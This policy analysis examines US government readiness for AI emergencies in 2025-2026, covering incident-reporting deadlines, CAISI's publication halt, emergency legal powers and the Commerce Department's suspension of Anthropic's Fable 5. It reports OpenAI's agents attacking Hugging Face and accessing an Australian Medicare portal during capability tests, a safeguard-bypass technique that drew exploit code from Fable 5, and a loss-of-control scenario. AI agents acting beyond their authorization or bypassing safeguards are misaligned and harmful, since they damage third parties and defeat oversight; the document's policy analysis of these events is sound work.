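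None of these laws requires companies to report directly to the US federal government. California may forward reports to federal officials but doesn't have to. Federal officials might therefore learn of an American company's accident from California or the EU, or from the news. Still, the laws weaken the claim that deregulation in 2025 left companies free to say nothing, because a company that must tell California has less reason to hide the same facts from CAISI.

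### Hugging Face: nine days to find the source

Two incidents in 2026 show how much time a reporting duty could have saved. From 11 to 13 July, attackers broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI found on 20 July that the attackers had probably been its own AI agents, which were running in a test of their hacking ability.

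OpenAI discovered the attack nine days after it started. A duty to report could not have shortened that delay, since OpenAI had nothing to report until then. The first warning came from the victim, three days after the attack ended. Officials learned from it that an attack had happened, but not who was behind it.

A duty to report could have made a difference only after the discovery on 20 July. If OpenAI told officials that day, the duty would have made no difference. If it was inclined to wait, New York's deadline would have limited the delay to three days, Europe's to five and California's to 15, had each applied. The next quarterly email under the 2024 draft wasn't due until 15 October, 87 days after the discovery.

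After Hugging Face disclosed the attack, a government coordinator could have tried to speed up the discovery of its cause by asking every frontier developer to check whether its own agents were responsible. This would have required someone whose job was to ask and who had enough technical knowledge to suspect an AI agent. Even then, it might have saved little time. The draft rule gave companies seven days to clarify their answers, so a company asked on 16 July would have had until 23 July, three days after OpenAI found the cause without being asked. Better monitoring of the agents could have saved more time, but requiring it would be direct oversight rather than a reporting channel.

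### The Medicare portal: 84 days to a report

News of the other incident took much longer to reach officials. On 18 June OpenAI's agents accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI knew of it in August and reported it to the government on 10 September, 84 days after the access.

Even if OpenAI found out on 1 August, 44 of those days had already passed. A reporting duty would not have shortened that part of the delay. The report came at most 40 days after discovery, and only ten days after if OpenAI found out on 31 August. The table shows what each deadline would have meant for the two incidents if the rule had been in force and had covered them.

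| Rule | Deadline | Recipient | Latest date for a Hugging Face report | Time saved on Medicare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | Department of Financial Services | 23 July | 7 to 37 days |
| EU code of practice, serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | EU AI Office | 25 July | 5 to 35 days |
| California's SB 53 | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services | 4 August | 0 to 25 days |
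| Draft federal rule of 2024 | Next quarterly notice | BIS | 15 October | None |

A strict deadline could have saved at most about five of the 12 weeks. That would have helped, because the agency that ran the portal could have started checking its records and fixing the weakness in early August. But the loss of Biden's reporting duty didn't cause the delay. If the 2024 draft had been in force, its next scheduled notice would have come 35 days after OpenAI reported the access.

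The existing laws were also a poor fit. New York's wasn't yet in force. California's probably wouldn't have covered unauthorized access to a portal that caused no death, injury or enormous damage, and a report to the state's emergency office wouldn't necessarily have reached Canberra. Europe's rules are meant to inform European authorities. A duty to notify the affected organization directly would have been more useful here than a faster report to a regulator in another country.

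Short deadlines also have drawbacks. A company that must report within 72 hours will often send guesses, and an office that receives many such reports needs staff to identify the serious ones. Deadlines that start at discovery can also give a company a reason not to look closely at what its agents do. The Medicare case suggests that this is the bigger risk, since more than half of the delay came before OpenAI knew about the incident.

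### What the government passes on

The government must also pass news on to those who can protect themselves. CAISI used to publish many of its findings. In its DeepSeek evaluations, for example, it warned businesses about security weaknesses before they adopted the models. In June 2026, the White House told CAISI to stop publishing. The reason was national security, according to Value The Markets' *Federal AI Testing Body Limits Public Findings Amid National Security Concerns*.

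There is a reasonable case for some secrecy, because attackers can use a detailed account of how well a model hacks to choose a model and decide what to try. The instruction came shortly after Executive Order 14409 classified the new testing of hacking ability. Under that order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and the security of military networks, decides when to share assessments with developers and researchers.

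Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, objected in a letter of 26 June (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He supported the effort to secure critical infrastructure and praised the NSA's expertise, but argued that published findings help outside researchers and let companies avoid unsafe Chinese models. He asked the White House to allow publication "to the extent possible". He made his objection in the name of American leadership in AI, so it is hard to dismiss as hostility to the administration's AI policy.

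In a letter on 13 August, Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick why the administration had blocked CAISI's reports and why CAISI had removed documents about its testing agreements (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). Khanna was especially concerned about propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. Under the AI Action Plan, CAISI was to study this and publish evaluations "as appropriate", but according to reports he cited, it left the subject out of its latest evaluations. He asked for answers by 1 September.

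Khanna's letter also shows that the halt wasn't complete. It quotes an assessment that CAISI and UK AISI published in July, after the instruction to stop. They tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and found that its safeguards didn't prevent it from attempting offensive cyber operations. Defenders still received a warning about a major foreign model within weeks of its release, but they can no longer expect CAISI to routinely publish its findings. A hospital or a small software company has no access to classified assessments, so to learn about a danger in an American model, it now depends on the developer's own account or on the NSA's director deciding to share more.

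## What legal powers could the government use in an AI emergency?

Suppose criminals are using a popular AI model to break into hospital networks, and the company running it won't switch it off. Congress has not created a standing authority for this case, meaning a legal power written in advance for a known kind of problem, so officials would have only older laws written for other purposes. Some of these laws provide emergency powers, which become available only when the president declares an emergency or finds that one exists.

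The most thorough guide to these laws is *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, a 2024 memorandum from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a legal research group. LawAI concludes that existing law can't support a full system for tracking and licensing advanced AI. Stopping one model for a few weeks is easier, and the Commerce Department did it in June 2026 with a single letter.

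### What the older laws allow

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, to ensure that industry produced what the military needed. The president can use it to make companies fill government orders first, allocate materials and facilities, subsidize production and demand information. During the COVID-19 pandemic, officials used it to get masks and ventilators made on the government's timetable.

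These powers help the government obtain things. To stop a model, officials would have to use them indirectly, for example by ordering a company to put other work ahead of it. LawAI calls a similar idea unprecedentedly aggressive. No president has used the allocation power since the end of the Cold War. The original Act also let the government requisition property. That power would be better suited to a data centre running a dangerous model, but Congress let it expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog.

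Lawyers also disagree about how far the power to demand information reaches. Biden used it to require reports on the largest models, and LawAI considers the main arguments against that use weak. Ball and Frazier (2026) argue in *Kicking the Tires* that the power doesn't let the government force a company to submit a model for testing, because its usual purpose is to find weak points in supply chains. Both views could be right, since the power might let officials require reports on what a model can do but not test it themselves.

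The Act also expires unless Congress renews it. Most of its powers lapsed on 30 September 2025, as Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse* explains, and Congress restored them only in November. The lapsed powers included the one behind Biden's reporting duty, which would therefore have had no legal basis for several weeks even if Trump had kept the order. Congress then extended the Act to January 2026 and again to 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). Trump invoked it again in October to spend $150 million on fuel production, as CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act* reports, which suggests that Congress had extended it once more.

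The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a president who has declared a national emergency investigate, regulate or prohibit transactions that involve a foreign country or person. Presidents mainly use it for sanctions. The threat must come at least in substantial part from abroad, so the Act is easier to apply to a foreign model or customer than to an American company serving Americans. It also exempts "informational materials", and LawAI thinks it is unclear whether these include model weights. In February 2026 the Supreme Court held that the Act doesn't authorize tariffs, so a president now has more reason to doubt that judges would accept a bold new reading of it.

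Section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934 comes closest to letting the government shut down AI systems. Once the president has proclaimed a war or national emergency, the government may shut down or take over radio stations and any device that emits electromagnetic radiation and could help someone navigate from more than five miles away. The government could argue that this includes data centre computers. But LawAI writes that no president has used the section, and that nobody can be confident a court would apply a law about radio to AI.

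Other agencies have narrower powers. The Federal Trade Commission can sue over unfair or deceptive practices, and some of its settlements have required companies to delete models built on illegally collected data, but that process would take far longer than an evening. CISA can do more for the hospitals. If its director finds that a significant cyber incident is about to happen, a special fund can pay for help finding weaknesses and repairing systems, as Ball and Frazier explain. CISA would need staff for that work, and it has lost more than 1,000 employees since Trump returned to office, according to Mother Jones' *It feels like everything is breaking, and it's not even hackers* (2026).

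In May 2026, Ball and Frazier found no sound basis for compulsory testing in the first three of these laws. They did not discuss export controls, which the Commerce Department used against a model five weeks later.

Export controls are meant to keep American goods, software and technical knowledge out of hostile hands. BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that runs them, keeps a list of more than 3,000 items that need a licence. It can also send a company an "is-informed" letter, which requires a licence for a particular export because of how the recipient might use it. BIS doesn't have to consult the public first, and the letter takes effect at once. In August 2022, BIS used one to restrict Nvidia's sales of certain chips to China and Russia.

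Under these rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign employee can count as an export even inside the United States. The rules generally don't apply to software that anyone may download. Courts in the 1990s struck down controls on publishing encryption software because they restricted free speech. LawAI thinks the case for restricting model weights may be stronger, since weights instruct a computer and no human can read them.

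### The May draft and the June order

In the weeks before the June letter, officials argued over what powers and procedures they wanted. Mythos had shown that an AI model could find serious flaws in widely used software, and The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself* describes three factions that drew different lessons from it. The Commerce Department wanted to build on CAISI's agreements with companies. The Office of the National Cyber Director proposed a large testing centre under the Director of National Intelligence, but Commerce officials objected that companies would be less willing to cooperate with spy agencies. Aides close to the industry argued that any regulation could slow American companies down.

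Trump was due to sign an executive order on 21 May, but he cancelled the ceremony at the last minute. Axios obtained and published the draft. According to The Next Web, it would have given CAISI a formal mandate, set up safety testing before release and created reporting requirements for developers of the most powerful systems. Trump's allies in Silicon Valley complained that it repeated Biden's approach.

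The order Trump signed on 2 June was a compromise. It set up a clearinghouse for agencies to deal with software vulnerabilities, kept testing before release voluntary, and gave the government no power to block a model.

Fable 5 had already undergone testing of that kind. Anthropic reports in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the US government, UK AISI and private groups spent thousands of hours in total trying to get round the model's safeguards before its launch. Ten days after the order was issued, the government decided that this testing wasn't enough.

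### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5 was for the public and had much stronger safeguards than Mythos 5. Only a small number of trusted organizations received Mythos 5, for defensive security work.

At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, requiring it to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign person, including those in the United States and the company's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but gave no reason, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg report. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone that night.

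Lutnick had therefore not ordered anyone to take the models offline. A company that could verify nationality could have complied with his order and kept serving Americans, including American criminals. The models went offline because, without that ability, there was no narrower way to comply.

The evidence behind the letter was a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic maintains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that this was routine defensive work. The company tested a range of weaker models and found that all of them, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

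Anthropic had an interest in playing the problem down, and outsiders can't easily check its account. When Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* appeared soon afterwards, the government had published neither the letter nor its reasons. Officials gave Anthropic only verbal evidence at first, according to Engadget's *Anthropic blocks all customers' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Anthropic is also the source for the claim that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong.

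Lutnick formally made the decision, but Transformer describes it as the outcome of a struggle for influence among people close to the president, including his former AI adviser David Sacks, his chief of staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and several business leaders. Lutnick appears to have had less influence. Politico named seven officials who took part in the early discussions. The director of CAISI was not among them, though he was reportedly briefed on what the models could do.

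The rest of the dispute was about how to lift the restriction. Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce Department officials on 15 June, and Bessent and Wiles pressed the department to work with the company to restore access. Fortune (2026) reports that on 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", citing "significant progress". He withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 was back in public use the next day.

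By then Anthropic had trained a classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the Amazon technique. The company says the classifier blocks the technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but admits that it also blocks harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, prompt notice of serious ways to bypass their safeguards, and staff and computing power for joint research. It had cooperated with government testing before, but it made these commitments while the Commerce Department was deciding whether to let it sell its main product.

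### GPT-5.6: a request instead of an order

The government treated OpenAI's new model, GPT-5.6, more gently. It delayed the model's release and then approved it, according to Transformer. Mayer Brown's legal briefing *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes an unnamed developer whose case matches OpenAI's. On 26 June, this developer announced that it had shown its new models to the government and, at the government's request, would release them first to a small group of trusted partners. It called this a "short-term step" while the two sides worked out a repeatable process.

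The company cited no legal order, and the government may not have needed one. The company had just watched a competitor lose its best models for two weeks and could guess that the same might happen to it if it refused. The restriction also caused less disruption because it began before the public had access, so nobody lost a service they relied on. But an informal request gives customers no decision to challenge in court.

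### Was the old power good enough?

On a favourable view, the June directive shows that the government can act without a new law. Officials restricted two models within days of learning of a possible danger, and lifted the restriction when the company fixed the fault. They also obtained promises of closer cooperation. If the Amazon technique had been as dangerous as they feared, speed would have mattered much more than the fine points of law.

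The opposite view is that Commerce improvised with a power that Congress had created for foreign trade. Mayer Brown explains that Lutnick relied on two provisions. One authorizes interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets BIS require a licence where goods might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Lutnick used them to restrict access by all foreigners, whatever their country or purpose, and Mayer Brown finds no precedent for this.

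Under the letter, using a model over the internet also counted as exporting it. BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software is not an export, and those opinions were still on its website. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS authority over remote access, which suggests some legislators think it lacks that authority now.

An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive, arguing that it exceeded the government's powers. The government withdrew the controls after 18 days, so the court may never rule on the case. If it doesn't, a future Commerce Secretary considering a similar letter won't know whether it would be lawful, even though the first one worked.

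Existing law offered a more orderly method. Mayer Brown points out that once officials know which technical features worry them, BIS can publish a temporary control that applies to every model with those features. That would have told other developers whether their models were restricted. It would also have forced officials to explain why Fable 5 was restricted when the weaker models that could do the same thing were not.

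Even if the directive was lawful, an export rule would do little in several likely emergencies. It controls who receives a model, but has little effect on what the model does inside the company that made it. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, during one of the company's own tests, a licence requirement could at most have kept OpenAI's foreign staff away from the system. Officials also cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded. And a company with better identity checks than Anthropic's could keep serving American users under the rule, as in the example of the hospitals.

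The June directive shows that the government can frighten or inconvenience a cooperative company into stopping a dangerous model. That may be enough in many cases, because large American developers have offices, customers and investors to lose. But the directive doesn't show that the government could reliably stop such a model.

This gap in the law predates the deregulation of 2025. Biden's order gave no official the power to suspend a model. The closest thing to a published standard was a rule from January 2025, Biden's last month in office, that extended export controls to the weights of some advanced models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. But the rule covered weights, not use of a model over the internet, so it wouldn't have justified the June letter even if the administration had kept it.

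### Who would lead?

A plan for an AI emergency would name the official in charge, the experts to consult and the options to consider first. The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance, finds that no federal plan sets out what should happen when an AI system crosses a dangerous capability threshold. The June events fit that finding, since a plan would have made it harder for rival advisers to use their access to the president to settle the matter.

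The government is better prepared for cyberattacks in general. *The US has drawn up emergency plans*, a post by the blogger seemorerocks, reposts a Newsweek report that the government has plans for a "black"-level attack, one that threatens lives, critical infrastructure or the stability of the government. Such plans would help if someone used AI to attack a power grid. They would help less with deciding whether to suspend a model that hasn't yet hurt anyone, or how to contain one that its developer no longer controls.

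Exercises could reveal such gaps, but the two that CISA ran in 2024 took place before Mythos existed. Participants could not have rehearsed the choice that officials faced in June 2026, when the model was already on sale, a report about its safeguards was disputed, and there was no agreed measure of how serious the problem was. Anthropic is now drafting such a measure with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The measure would rate each method of bypassing a model's safeguards by how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, and how easy it is to use and to find. The companies invited other developers to join, but a government plan would need to specify who decides when companies disagree about a score.

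A run of technical failures in November 2026 showed how hard it can be even to identify the kind of emergency under way. Within about a week, faults halted US air travel, interrupted banking services at JPMorgan Chase and took down Microsoft's email. JPMorgan blamed a software bug and Microsoft a network upgrade. According to Mother Jones, Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, was among those who believed the outages were so strange that they must have a common cause. But the homeland security secretary attributed them to ageing computer systems and ruled out cyberattacks, according to bdnews24's *US senators warn White House that AI-enabled cyber threats are outpacing defences* (2026). If AI played a role, it may have been an indirect one. Senator Mark Warner suggested that AI was finding flaws so quickly that organizations were straining their systems by installing all the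 repairs at once. Only one recent failure, in an internal NSA communications system, had a publicly confirmed link to AI, and it happened while staff were installing such a repair.

In October, Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, asked Clayton for a national strategy on AI safety and cyberdefence. On 18 November they wrote again to warn that the country's defences were not keeping pace.

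### China's plan on paper

China has gone further in writing AI into its emergency planning. Its national emergency plan of February 2025 calls for monitoring and prevention in AI security, as it does for earthquakes and infectious diseases. Chinese law divides emergency management into prevention, early warning, response and recovery. In September 2025 a national standards committee, TC260, published guidelines that apply these phases to companies offering generative AI. The guidelines sort incidents into ten categories with four levels of severity and recommend automatically monitoring a model's inputs and outputs.

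Chinese developers therefore have a set procedure to follow, and officials have an existing scale for rating an incident's severity. China can also build on its direct oversight, since providers of many public-facing models must register them and pass a security assessment before release.

But the guidelines are advice to companies, and *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes the country's preparations as underdeveloped. Existing Chinese rules mostly deal with harmful content and ordinary security faults, not catastrophes. Zhang and colleagues want regulators to make developers test for catastrophic risks and commit in advance to what they will do if a model becomes too dangerous. California, unlike China, already requires large developers to publish and follow such commitments, though the US federal government is behind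 China on emergency planning.

A plan is also easier to write in a country like China, where officials can give companies orders with little fear of the courts. The American government must settle legal questions before it can act, such as whether using a model over the internet counts as an export, so the United States would gain more than China from a law that answers them in advance.

### Would new powers invite abuse?

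Critics of emergency powers object that presidents will use them for purposes other than emergencies. Phil Gramm, a former Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, called the Defense Production Act "the most powerful and potentially dangerous American law". The National Taxpayers Union, which campaigns for lower taxes and smaller government, quotes him in *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing*, its attack on Biden's AI order. The group saw the order's reporting duty as a step towards licensing AI indirectly. It warned that companies would invest less if any president could declare their industry a matter of national defence.

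Part of this critique is now out of date. The National Taxpayers Union thought there was little proof that AI was connected to national defence, and noted that a $5 million prize for a model as good as a Mathematical Olympiad gold medallist was still unclaimed. Within about three years, a Republican administration was restricting a model on national-security grounds.

Its warning about presidents has held up better. In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, which had refused to give the military unrestricted use of its models, and then designated the company a supply-chain risk. In June the government targeted Anthropic with the export directive, and Just Security notes that some observers suspected it had singled the company out because of the earlier quarrel. No public evidence settles this, but the suspicion was reasonable, since Lutnick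 gave no reasons and weaker models could do the same thing. *The Defense Production Act* (Grabow, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, finds that presidents of both parties have turned the Act into a general tool for intervening in the economy. Trump's use of it to bring down fuel prices that October is a good example, especially since experts told CBS News that it would have little effect.

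The usual reply is that these are abuses of vague old powers, and that a narrow power written for AI would be safer. Congress has given regulators a similarly narrow power to wind down failing banks. Although Anthropic has more to fear from such a power than most companies, it wrote in its June statement that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent and fair process set by statute. The National Taxpayers Union also wants Congress to define the permitted uses of the Defense Production Act more tightly and to approve new interpretations, or at least put a time limit on them.

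A new AI power could be used more widely than Congress intended if it had a loose trigger or no expiry date. Congress passed the International Emergency Economic Powers Act in 1977 partly to rein in an older wartime law, but presidents went on to rely on it in 65 of the 71 national emergencies that LawAI counts. A new power would also do little to prevent abuse if the older powers stayed available, because an official who couldn't meet the new law's conditions could send another export letter instead. To prevent this, Congress would have to make the new procedure the only lawful way to suspend a model.

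The events of June suggest that such a law should also require officials to give the company their evidence in writing and obtain a technical finding from CAISI. The suspension would end after a short period unless a judge extended it. Under these conditions, Commerce could still have acted on 12 June if it honestly feared a serious attack, but it would soon have had to explain to a judge why it had restricted Fable 5 but not the weaker models that could do the same thing.

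Legislators had other aims in the summer of 2026. According to Transformer, the AI Security and Innovation Act, a bill before the House, would establish CAISI in law and allow it a budget of up to $20 million. The Great American AI Act, still a discussion draft, would require developers to have a licensed outside auditor but would not require them to follow the auditor's advice.

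## How much of the gap did the 2025 turn cause?

When the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026, the government had no plan for such a decision, and CAISI's appropriation was only $10 million a year. Both problems predate the 2025 turn to deregulation. The government had no such plan under Biden either, and Congress first set the $10 million appropriation while he was still president.

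### The gaps in 2024

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024), written while Biden's order was in force, used three main scenarios to examine how well the federal government could cope with an AI emergency. In the first, a company hands much of its AI research to an AI system, and progress speeds up until the company loses control. In the second, a foreign state steals the weights of a powerful model, probably with an insider's help. In the third, a company lets anyone download a model's weights, and within months somebody finds a cheap way to bypass the safeguards, which makes biological weapons easier to build. For each scenario, the researchers asked how officials would find out, what they could do, and what was missing.

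They found gaps at every stage. The order would not have required a company to report a dangerous ability it noticed outside a formal safety test. If a worried employee contacted the government, the official who took the call might not know whom to tell. A senior official might not see why a model that is good at AI research is a security threat. Officials who did see the threat would have had no plan to follow. The National Preparedness Report, which reviews the country's readiness for disasters, did not cover AI. Its 2023 edition found significant gaps in planning, training and exercises for disasters in general, so the weakness wasn't limited to AI.

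Wasil and colleagues used hypothetical scenarios and ran no exercise with real officials, so they could identify gaps in the formal arrangements but not measure how people would have performed. Their warning about unclear responsibilities has held up well, since rival advisers competed to decide the government's response to Fable 5.

They made ten recommendations, including an AI emergency office, a hotline staffed by people who would recognise an AI emergency, inspectors stationed inside companies, and regular drills. CISA's two exercises in 2024 were a start on the drills. Biden's order did not provide for the office or the inspectors.

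The AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, was also insecure under Biden. He asked Congress to give it considerably more than $10 million for fiscal 2025, but Congress did not. The Commerce Department had set the institute up under its own long-standing powers, so it survived the revocation of Biden's order, but no law required it to exist. Members of both parties sponsored bills to give it a basis in law. A coalition of more than 45 companies, universities and other groups supported the idea, including Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon and Palantir, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation, which helped lead the coalition. Congress passed none of the bills before its term ended in January 2025. CAISI still had no legal basis of its own in June 2026, when a House committee approved another bill, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026)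 reports. Deregulation is a poor explanation for this, because Congress had already failed to pass such a law in 2024, under a president who supported the institute and with much of the industry in favor.

### Three counterfactuals

If a president had kept Biden's order and Congress had kept funding the institute as before, the institute would have had about as much money as CAISI actually got. This is a guess from thin evidence, because Congress settled only the 2024 figure well before the turn and did not pass a full-year budget for fiscal 2025 until March 2025. A different president might also have pressed harder for an increase after Mythos.

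On this path the government would mostly have gained information. The Commerce Department would probably have finished its rule on quarterly reports. If it had done so by the end of September 2025, it would have received up to five rounds of notices by the end of October 2026, and its staff would have had a year's practice reading companies' answers. A second draft rule, from January 2024, would have made cloud-computing companies report foreign customers trying to train large AI models on American machines. Americans for Responsible Innovation notes that Trump's freeze on pending regulations also covered this rule. The rule was relevant to the threat of a foreign power building a dangerous model, which Wasil and colleagues took seriously and which American developers' reports would not have covered.

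If Congress had met the request for fiscal 2025, CAISI would have been much larger. For scale, the Trump administration later requested $27 million for fiscal 2027. At Egan and colleagues' cost per employee, that would pay for about 79 people, some 50 more than the present appropriation would, if none of it went to computing. CAISI falls far short of the size the 2025 request would have allowed, but the 2025 turn explains little of that gap, because Congress declined to fund the larger institute the Biden administration requested and had not yet agreed to fund the one the Trump administration requested.

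In the last counterfactual, agencies carried out every preparedness task in the administration's own July 2025 AI Action Plan. This comparison has the advantage of not assuming that Biden's policy was right. The shortfall it measures is a failure to carry out planned work, which can happen whatever a government's view of regulation.

### The Action Plan's preparedness tasks

Both halves of Trump's policy appear in the plan's text, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies. The plan praises the revocation of an order that "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime", and a few pages later it gives CAISI new evaluation work. One of its headings, on the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* website, is "Promote Mature Federal Capacity for AI Incident Response". Cybersecurity Dive reported that, under this heading, CAISI was to work with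 industry to include AI in the standards and methods of incident-response teams. CyberScoop reported that CISA was to revise its guidance so that responders would consult each agency's chief AI officer.

The plan also called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC), through which companies and the government would warn each other of threats. Similar centres exist for individual industries, such as banking. A researcher at IAPS, a think tank that works on AI security, welcomed the proposal as part of a "nervous system" for AI threats. But when Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, spoke to reporters some months later, the proposal was still a draft memo passing between agencies, with no timetable for the centre, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

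In July 2026 the White House launched Gold Eagle, a project similar to the AI-ISAC and run jointly by the Treasury, the Department of Homeland Security and the Pentagon (Gold, 2026, *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*). Companies use it to avoid searching for the same software flaws twice, and engineers from industry and government decide which flaws to fix first. Gold Eagle improves preparedness, but it is narrower than the AI-ISAC, which would also have handled news of phishing campaigns, self-directing malware and weaknesses in AI models.

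The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) is the fullest check on the plan. It audits all 103 recommendations as of 27 August 2026 and rates seven as complete, 54 as partly carried out and nine as in progress. It finds no public evidence for judging the other 33. Most of the recommendations are about subjects such as energy, exports and job training, so the totals are little help in judging preparedness. The table lists the main tasks that would help in a crisis.

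| Task | Position by autumn 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Test frontier models for national-security risks | Running; CAISI has published assessments of DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 | Wilson Center |
| Set up the AI-ISAC | Last reported as a draft memo; Gold Eagle does part of the job | Cybersecurity Dive, Gold |
| Bring AI into incident-response standards and CISA's playbooks | The audit's account mentions no result | Wilson Center |
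| Advise companies on weaknesses specific to AI systems | The audit's account mentions no result | Wilson Center |
| Secure priority access to computing for the military in an emergency | The audit's account mentions no result | Wilson Center |
| Set standards for high-security AI data centres | NIST has issued a first draft on threats and basic protections | Wilson Center |
| Strengthen screening of orders for synthetic DNA | No government-wide replacement for the 2024 framework | Wilson Center |
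| Let DNA suppliers share news of suspicious customers | No such mechanism found | Wilson Center |

Some security work is secret, so an agency may have done work that it hasn't published. Still, it is fairly clear that CAISI managed the testing with the staff it had, while most of the tasks that needed several agencies and companies to agree made slow progress or none that outsiders can see. The Wilson Center finds a similar pattern across the whole plan, with the most progress on tasks that a department could finish by issuing a document. It adds that the public record doesn't yet show how other agencies use CAISI's test findings.

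The DNA rules show that 2025 was not a complete break with earlier policy. Biden's 2024 framework still applies to federally funded research, partly because the government was slow to replace it. Recipients of that funding must buy from suppliers that attest to screening their orders.

The administration increasingly worked outside the plan, so counting only the plan's tasks would understate what it built. *One year in, US security response tests AI Action Plan* (Whitford and Dress, 2026) says the White House's approach to security had "veered" from the plan. CISA created a forum for exchanging warnings with the operators of critical infrastructure (Edwards, 2026, *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security*). In October 2026 the government's chief information security officers were preparing their second government-wide tabletop exercise (MeriTalk, *Federal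 CISO*). That exercise deals with incident response across agencies, and would not by itself prepare anyone to decide whether to suspend a commercial model.

The new arrangements don't always use existing capacity. CISA has the closest ties to infrastructure operators, but the White House has left it out of public discussion of its AI task force, according to Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force, CISA is conspicuously*. Experts warned Geller that the task force could stumble without CISA.

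### Four causes

Neglect before 2025 explains the lack of an emergency plan, the lack of a law behind CAISI and most of the uncertainty over legal powers. It also explains much of why CAISI's budget is small. The Trump administration bears some responsibility for not fixing these weaknesses sooner, but a government that carried on as before would have had them too.

The change of AI policy ended the work on reporting. It probably also slowed other government work, though that is harder to measure. In January 2025, Americans for Responsible Innovation expected career officials to stop new work under a revoked order, wind down whatever the new administration disliked, and resume the rest only with approval. An office that spends half a year waiting for approval may lose its best people even if no one formally decides to cut it.

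General cuts to the federal workforce did more visible damage, including at CISA and the DHS AI Corps, but they were not a cost of deregulating AI. The same president adopted both policies within weeks, and both arguably expressed a belief that government should do less, but that is a fair complaint about the administration as a whole.

The 200 or so AI experts hired under Biden are the hardest case to attribute, since either policy could have driven them out. Some held jobs that existed because of the order, and others were recent recruits in agencies that were losing staff of every kind. The cause matters because theirs is the largest recorded loss of AI staff.

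The 2026 disputes at CAISI arose separately, and the quarrel with Anthropic and rivalry over who should control the testing explain them better than a dislike of regulation does. When CAISI changed directors and stopped publishing, the administration wanted more testing than it had a year before. A statute could have given CAISI's leaders some protection, so the failure of the bills in 2024 made the disputes more damaging.

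### Does deregulation have to cost capacity?

In American aviation, deregulation and a severe loss of government staff happened within a few years of each other but had separate causes. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 phased out federal control of fares and routes. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft and airlines and runs air traffic control, kept its safety mandate. The FAA lost the staff in August 1981, when President Ronald Reagan dismissed more than 11,000 striking air traffic controllers. Because a labour dispute caused that loss, it would be odd to count it as a cost of airline deregulation.

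The comparison with airline deregulation works less well for the reporting duty. In 1978 Congress removed economic rules and left the safety rules alone, so the FAA's inspectors could still demand records and ground an unsafe aircraft. Trump revoked a safety duty that also gave the government information. To match that, Congress would have had to excuse airlines from reporting safety problems while still paying people to study those problems with less information.

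A government can favour light regulation and still pay for expertise. *Keep the Mission, Expand the Resources* (2026), in the free-market Manhattan Institute's *City Journal*, argues that CAISI has the right focus but needs more capacity. In Britain, UK AISI became several times larger than CAISI while testing models by voluntary agreement, which shows that the expertise doesn't depend on binding rules.

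### Which loss was larger?

Preparedness has one advantage over the rules that Trump removed. Wasil and colleagues argue that the government can invest in it "without affecting innovation", whatever people decide about regulation. Taxpayers pay for it, and companies don't have to delay products or seek permission. If they are right, cutting that capacity saved only salaries, whereas a critic of Biden's order can claim that its repeal brought some benefit to industry. This makes the loss of capacity worse on balance, even if both losses removed the same amount of protection. But the advantage is small here, because the reporting rule would have cost the industry so little.

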